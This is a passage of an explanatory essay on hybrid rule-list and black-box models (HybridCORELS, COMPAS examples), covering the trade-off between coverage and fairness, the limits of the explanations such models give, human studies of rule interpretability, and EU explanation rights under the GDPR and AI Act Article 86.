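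How much coverage the limit can remove depends on the owner's minimum, which still applies. With a minimum of 0.8, overall coverage on the training data can't fall below 80%. With a minimum of 0.5, a list could satisfy both the limit and the minimum by covering half of each group, which would lose the larger group 300 readable decisions without adding any for the smaller group.

The limit sometimes made the predictions fairer too. Among the highest-coverage COMPAS models in which the black box came first, tightening $\eta$ for gender from 0.25 to 0.05 narrowed the gap in positive prediction rates from about 0.22 to 0.16. The gap in true positive rates (the share of actual reoffenders whom the model identifies) fell from about 0.25 to 0.18. Other settings showed little or no improvement, and the limit did not make individual assignments noticeably less arbitrary.

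Each run constrained only one attribute, which can miss gaps between combined groups. Suppose the rules cover 90% of younger women and of older men, but only 50% of younger men and of older women. If the four groups are equally large, coverage is 70% for women, men, younger people and older people, so ICD is 0 for both gender and age. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

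### What "no rule matched" explains

A 27-year-old defendant with two prior crimes matches no rule in the COMPAS list. Suppose the random forest predicts that he will reoffend. If he asks why, the only explanation he can get from the list is that he is under 30 and has no more than five prior crimes, which he already knew. He would have received the same explanation if the forest had predicted the opposite.

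The answer has some use if his record is wrong. If he is really 30, correcting his age would bring him under the third rule, which predicts no reoffending. He can therefore challenge the facts that sent his case to the forest, but not how the forest made its prediction. He also can't conclude that the forest flagged him for being under 30, because its prediction may have depended on something else.

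Rules tend to cover the easy cases, as the first rule did in the juvenile survey, and leave the harder ones to the black box. The people who get a black-box prediction are therefore often those with the most reason to question it.

Rules that handle the easy cases could also lead people to trust the black box too much. Training selects rules for the cases where they do well, so the rules are not a representative sample of the system's decisions. A judge who reads three sensible rules might still assume that the forest behind them is equally sensible. Anyone who judged the juvenile system by the accuracy of its first rule would overestimate the black box's accuracy on the harder cases by about 24 percentage points.

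Visible rules might instead draw attention to what is left unexplained. The students who rated PIE's predictions trusted them less when the black box contributed 40%. An experiment could settle this by showing some people the whole hybrid and others only the black box, then comparing how often each group accepts the black box's mistakes.

### Certifying the rules and reviewing the rest

Ferry and colleagues suggest another benefit of partial coverage, though they do not test it. Because people can read the rules, someone might be able to certify that the system works safely on the cases the rules cover, which may be the majority. A committee of experts could then check the black box's decisions on the remaining cases, and would have fewer to check if the rules covered more.

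Reading the rules can establish some properties with certainty. For example, anyone can confirm that the COMPAS list never predicts reoffending for a person aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, whatever the forest does. The owner could replace the forest without certifying this again.

Reading a rule doesn't show how often it is right, so its accuracy has to be estimated from test data. If rules cover 700 test cases and get 70 wrong, their estimated error rate is 10%, with a margin of about 2.2 percentage points either way. That estimate holds only for people like those in the test data.

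The review could take a lot of staff time. At a coverage of 0.7, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a month leaves 3,000 for the committee. At ten minutes each, they would take 500 hours a month, roughly the work of three full-time employees. Checking a random sample would take less time and would give an estimate of the black box's error rate, but it wouldn't provide reasons to the people outside the sample.

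The value of the review also depends on how the experts do it. If they see only an unexplained prediction, they may have little basis for rejecting it. If they study each case and decide for themselves, they replace the black box, which helps only if they are more accurate than it is on these difficult cases. With good reviewers, a gap in coverage might benefit the group with lower coverage. In the opening example, 125 of the 200 cases that experts would review come from the smaller group.

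### When the population changes

Ferry and colleagues found that coverage on test data was close to coverage on training data, but they split the same dataset at random, so the mix of people hardly changed. In practice it can change a lot. If the smaller group in the example grew from 25% to 50% of the population, coverage would fall from 80% to 70% without any change in the rules:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7.$$

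The committee would then have 300 cases per thousand people instead of 200. HybridCORELS guarantees minimum coverage only on its training data, so it can't prevent this increase.

The owner can see a fall in coverage immediately, because counting the people who match a rule doesn't require waiting for outcomes. A fall in accuracy is harder to notice. One of the employment rules predicts that a household's reference person has a job if that person has no disability. In a recession, the rule would cover about as many people as before but be wrong more often. For a model that predicts reoffending within two years, the owner would have to wait two years to measure the errors fully. A certificate of accuracy therefore needs to state which population it applies to, and somebody has to keep checking outcomes for both covered and uncovered cases.

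### Do shorter models help people?

Limiting the number of rules in a model rests on the assumption that people understand shorter models better, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* calls simplicity a "practical proxy" for transparency. Studies of people using such models give the proxy some support, but also show aspects of transparency that it doesn't capture.

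*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describe experiments with rule sets that researchers wrote by hand to resemble learned ones. The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of newly defined concepts and the repetition of terms, then measured how quickly and accurately people completed tasks such as working out the result for a given case. According to the 2018 paper, almost every kind of added complexity slowed people down, but extra lines and new concepts had a much larger effect than repeated terms.

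A penalty on the number of rules therefore targets something that affects readers, but it doesn't account for unfamiliar concepts. The "thal" value in Wang's heart disease rules counts as one condition, like age, even though most readers would have to look it up.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who used models from five rule-based methods to predict two cases each. Students took less than half as long with the paper's own method, which produces compact rule sets, as with two older methods, CBA and Ripper. They were least accurate with Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, the only ordered lists in the comparison. The paper suggests that the "else-if" structure made the lists harder to follow, although the models also differed in other ways.

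*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted unordered rule sets faster and more accurately than ordered lists. Companion Rule Lists and HybridCORELS both produce ordered lists, so their models may be harder to use than their small number of rules suggests.

The amount of reading also varies from person to person. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures complexity by the number of operations needed to work out a model's output for a given input. By that measure, someone who matches the first rule in a list has little to check. The work is greatest for people who reach the black box, because they have to rule out every rule first, and they also get the least explanation.

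Shorter rules are not necessarily more convincing. For *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), researchers collected 1,002 judgments about which rule in a pair was more plausible, across 158 pairs. Participants did not favour shorter rules overall, and on two of the datasets they clearly preferred longer ones. They only judged the rules, so the result doesn't show that longer rules are easier to apply. But an owner who keeps rules as short as possible may end up with some that people can easily follow but don't believe.

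These studies asked people to apply or judge a model, which takes different skills from correcting one. The closest evidence on correction is a study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, in which volunteers made concept models more accurate by deleting misleading concepts. The volunteers edited weights on named concepts, so the result may not carry over to rule lists.

### What the law owes each person

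If a law gives each person a right to an explanation, explaining decisions to only 80% of people doesn't satisfy it. In the European Union, two laws matter most here.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but people can then usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

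Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies to decisions that rely on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system, covering the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to an unsigned guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right applies even when a person makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions.

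If a rule covers someone, it shows exactly how the system reached its output, but this may still not be a meaningful explanation. Wang's model of medical fundraising predicts failure for every appeal launched before the 18th of a month, and a patient who learned this would hardly feel the decision had been explained. If no rule covers someone, the organisation can describe the black box's role, but it needs another way to identify the main elements of the decision.

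That source could be the person who made the decision. Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, not an interpretable model. A loan officer who considered the black box's score along with other evidence could give her own reasons. If experts decided this way in every case the readable rules don't cover, only decisions that follow those rules would be fully automated. This seems the most promising legal case for a hybrid, but it depends on the experts making the decisions themselves instead of approving whatever the black box predicts.

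The date from which people can rely on Article 86 is less clear than it looks. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, which the EU published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, then postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

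- 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services.
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date in August 2026 did not change. On that reading, Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the provision that classifies those systems as high-risk is in the postponed Section 1, so an organisation could argue that it owes no explanations under Article 86 until December 2027. The GDPR's rights don't depend on this classification and apply in the meantime.

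European owners who want to measure coverage by ethnicity face another legal question, because the GDPR restricts the use of such data. According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Omnibus extends an existing permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, so that it also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that build or use other AI systems. The permission applies only where strictly necessary, and only to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. It is uncertain whether a gap in coverage would qualify by itself, since one can exist even when the groups receive equally accurate and favourable decisions.
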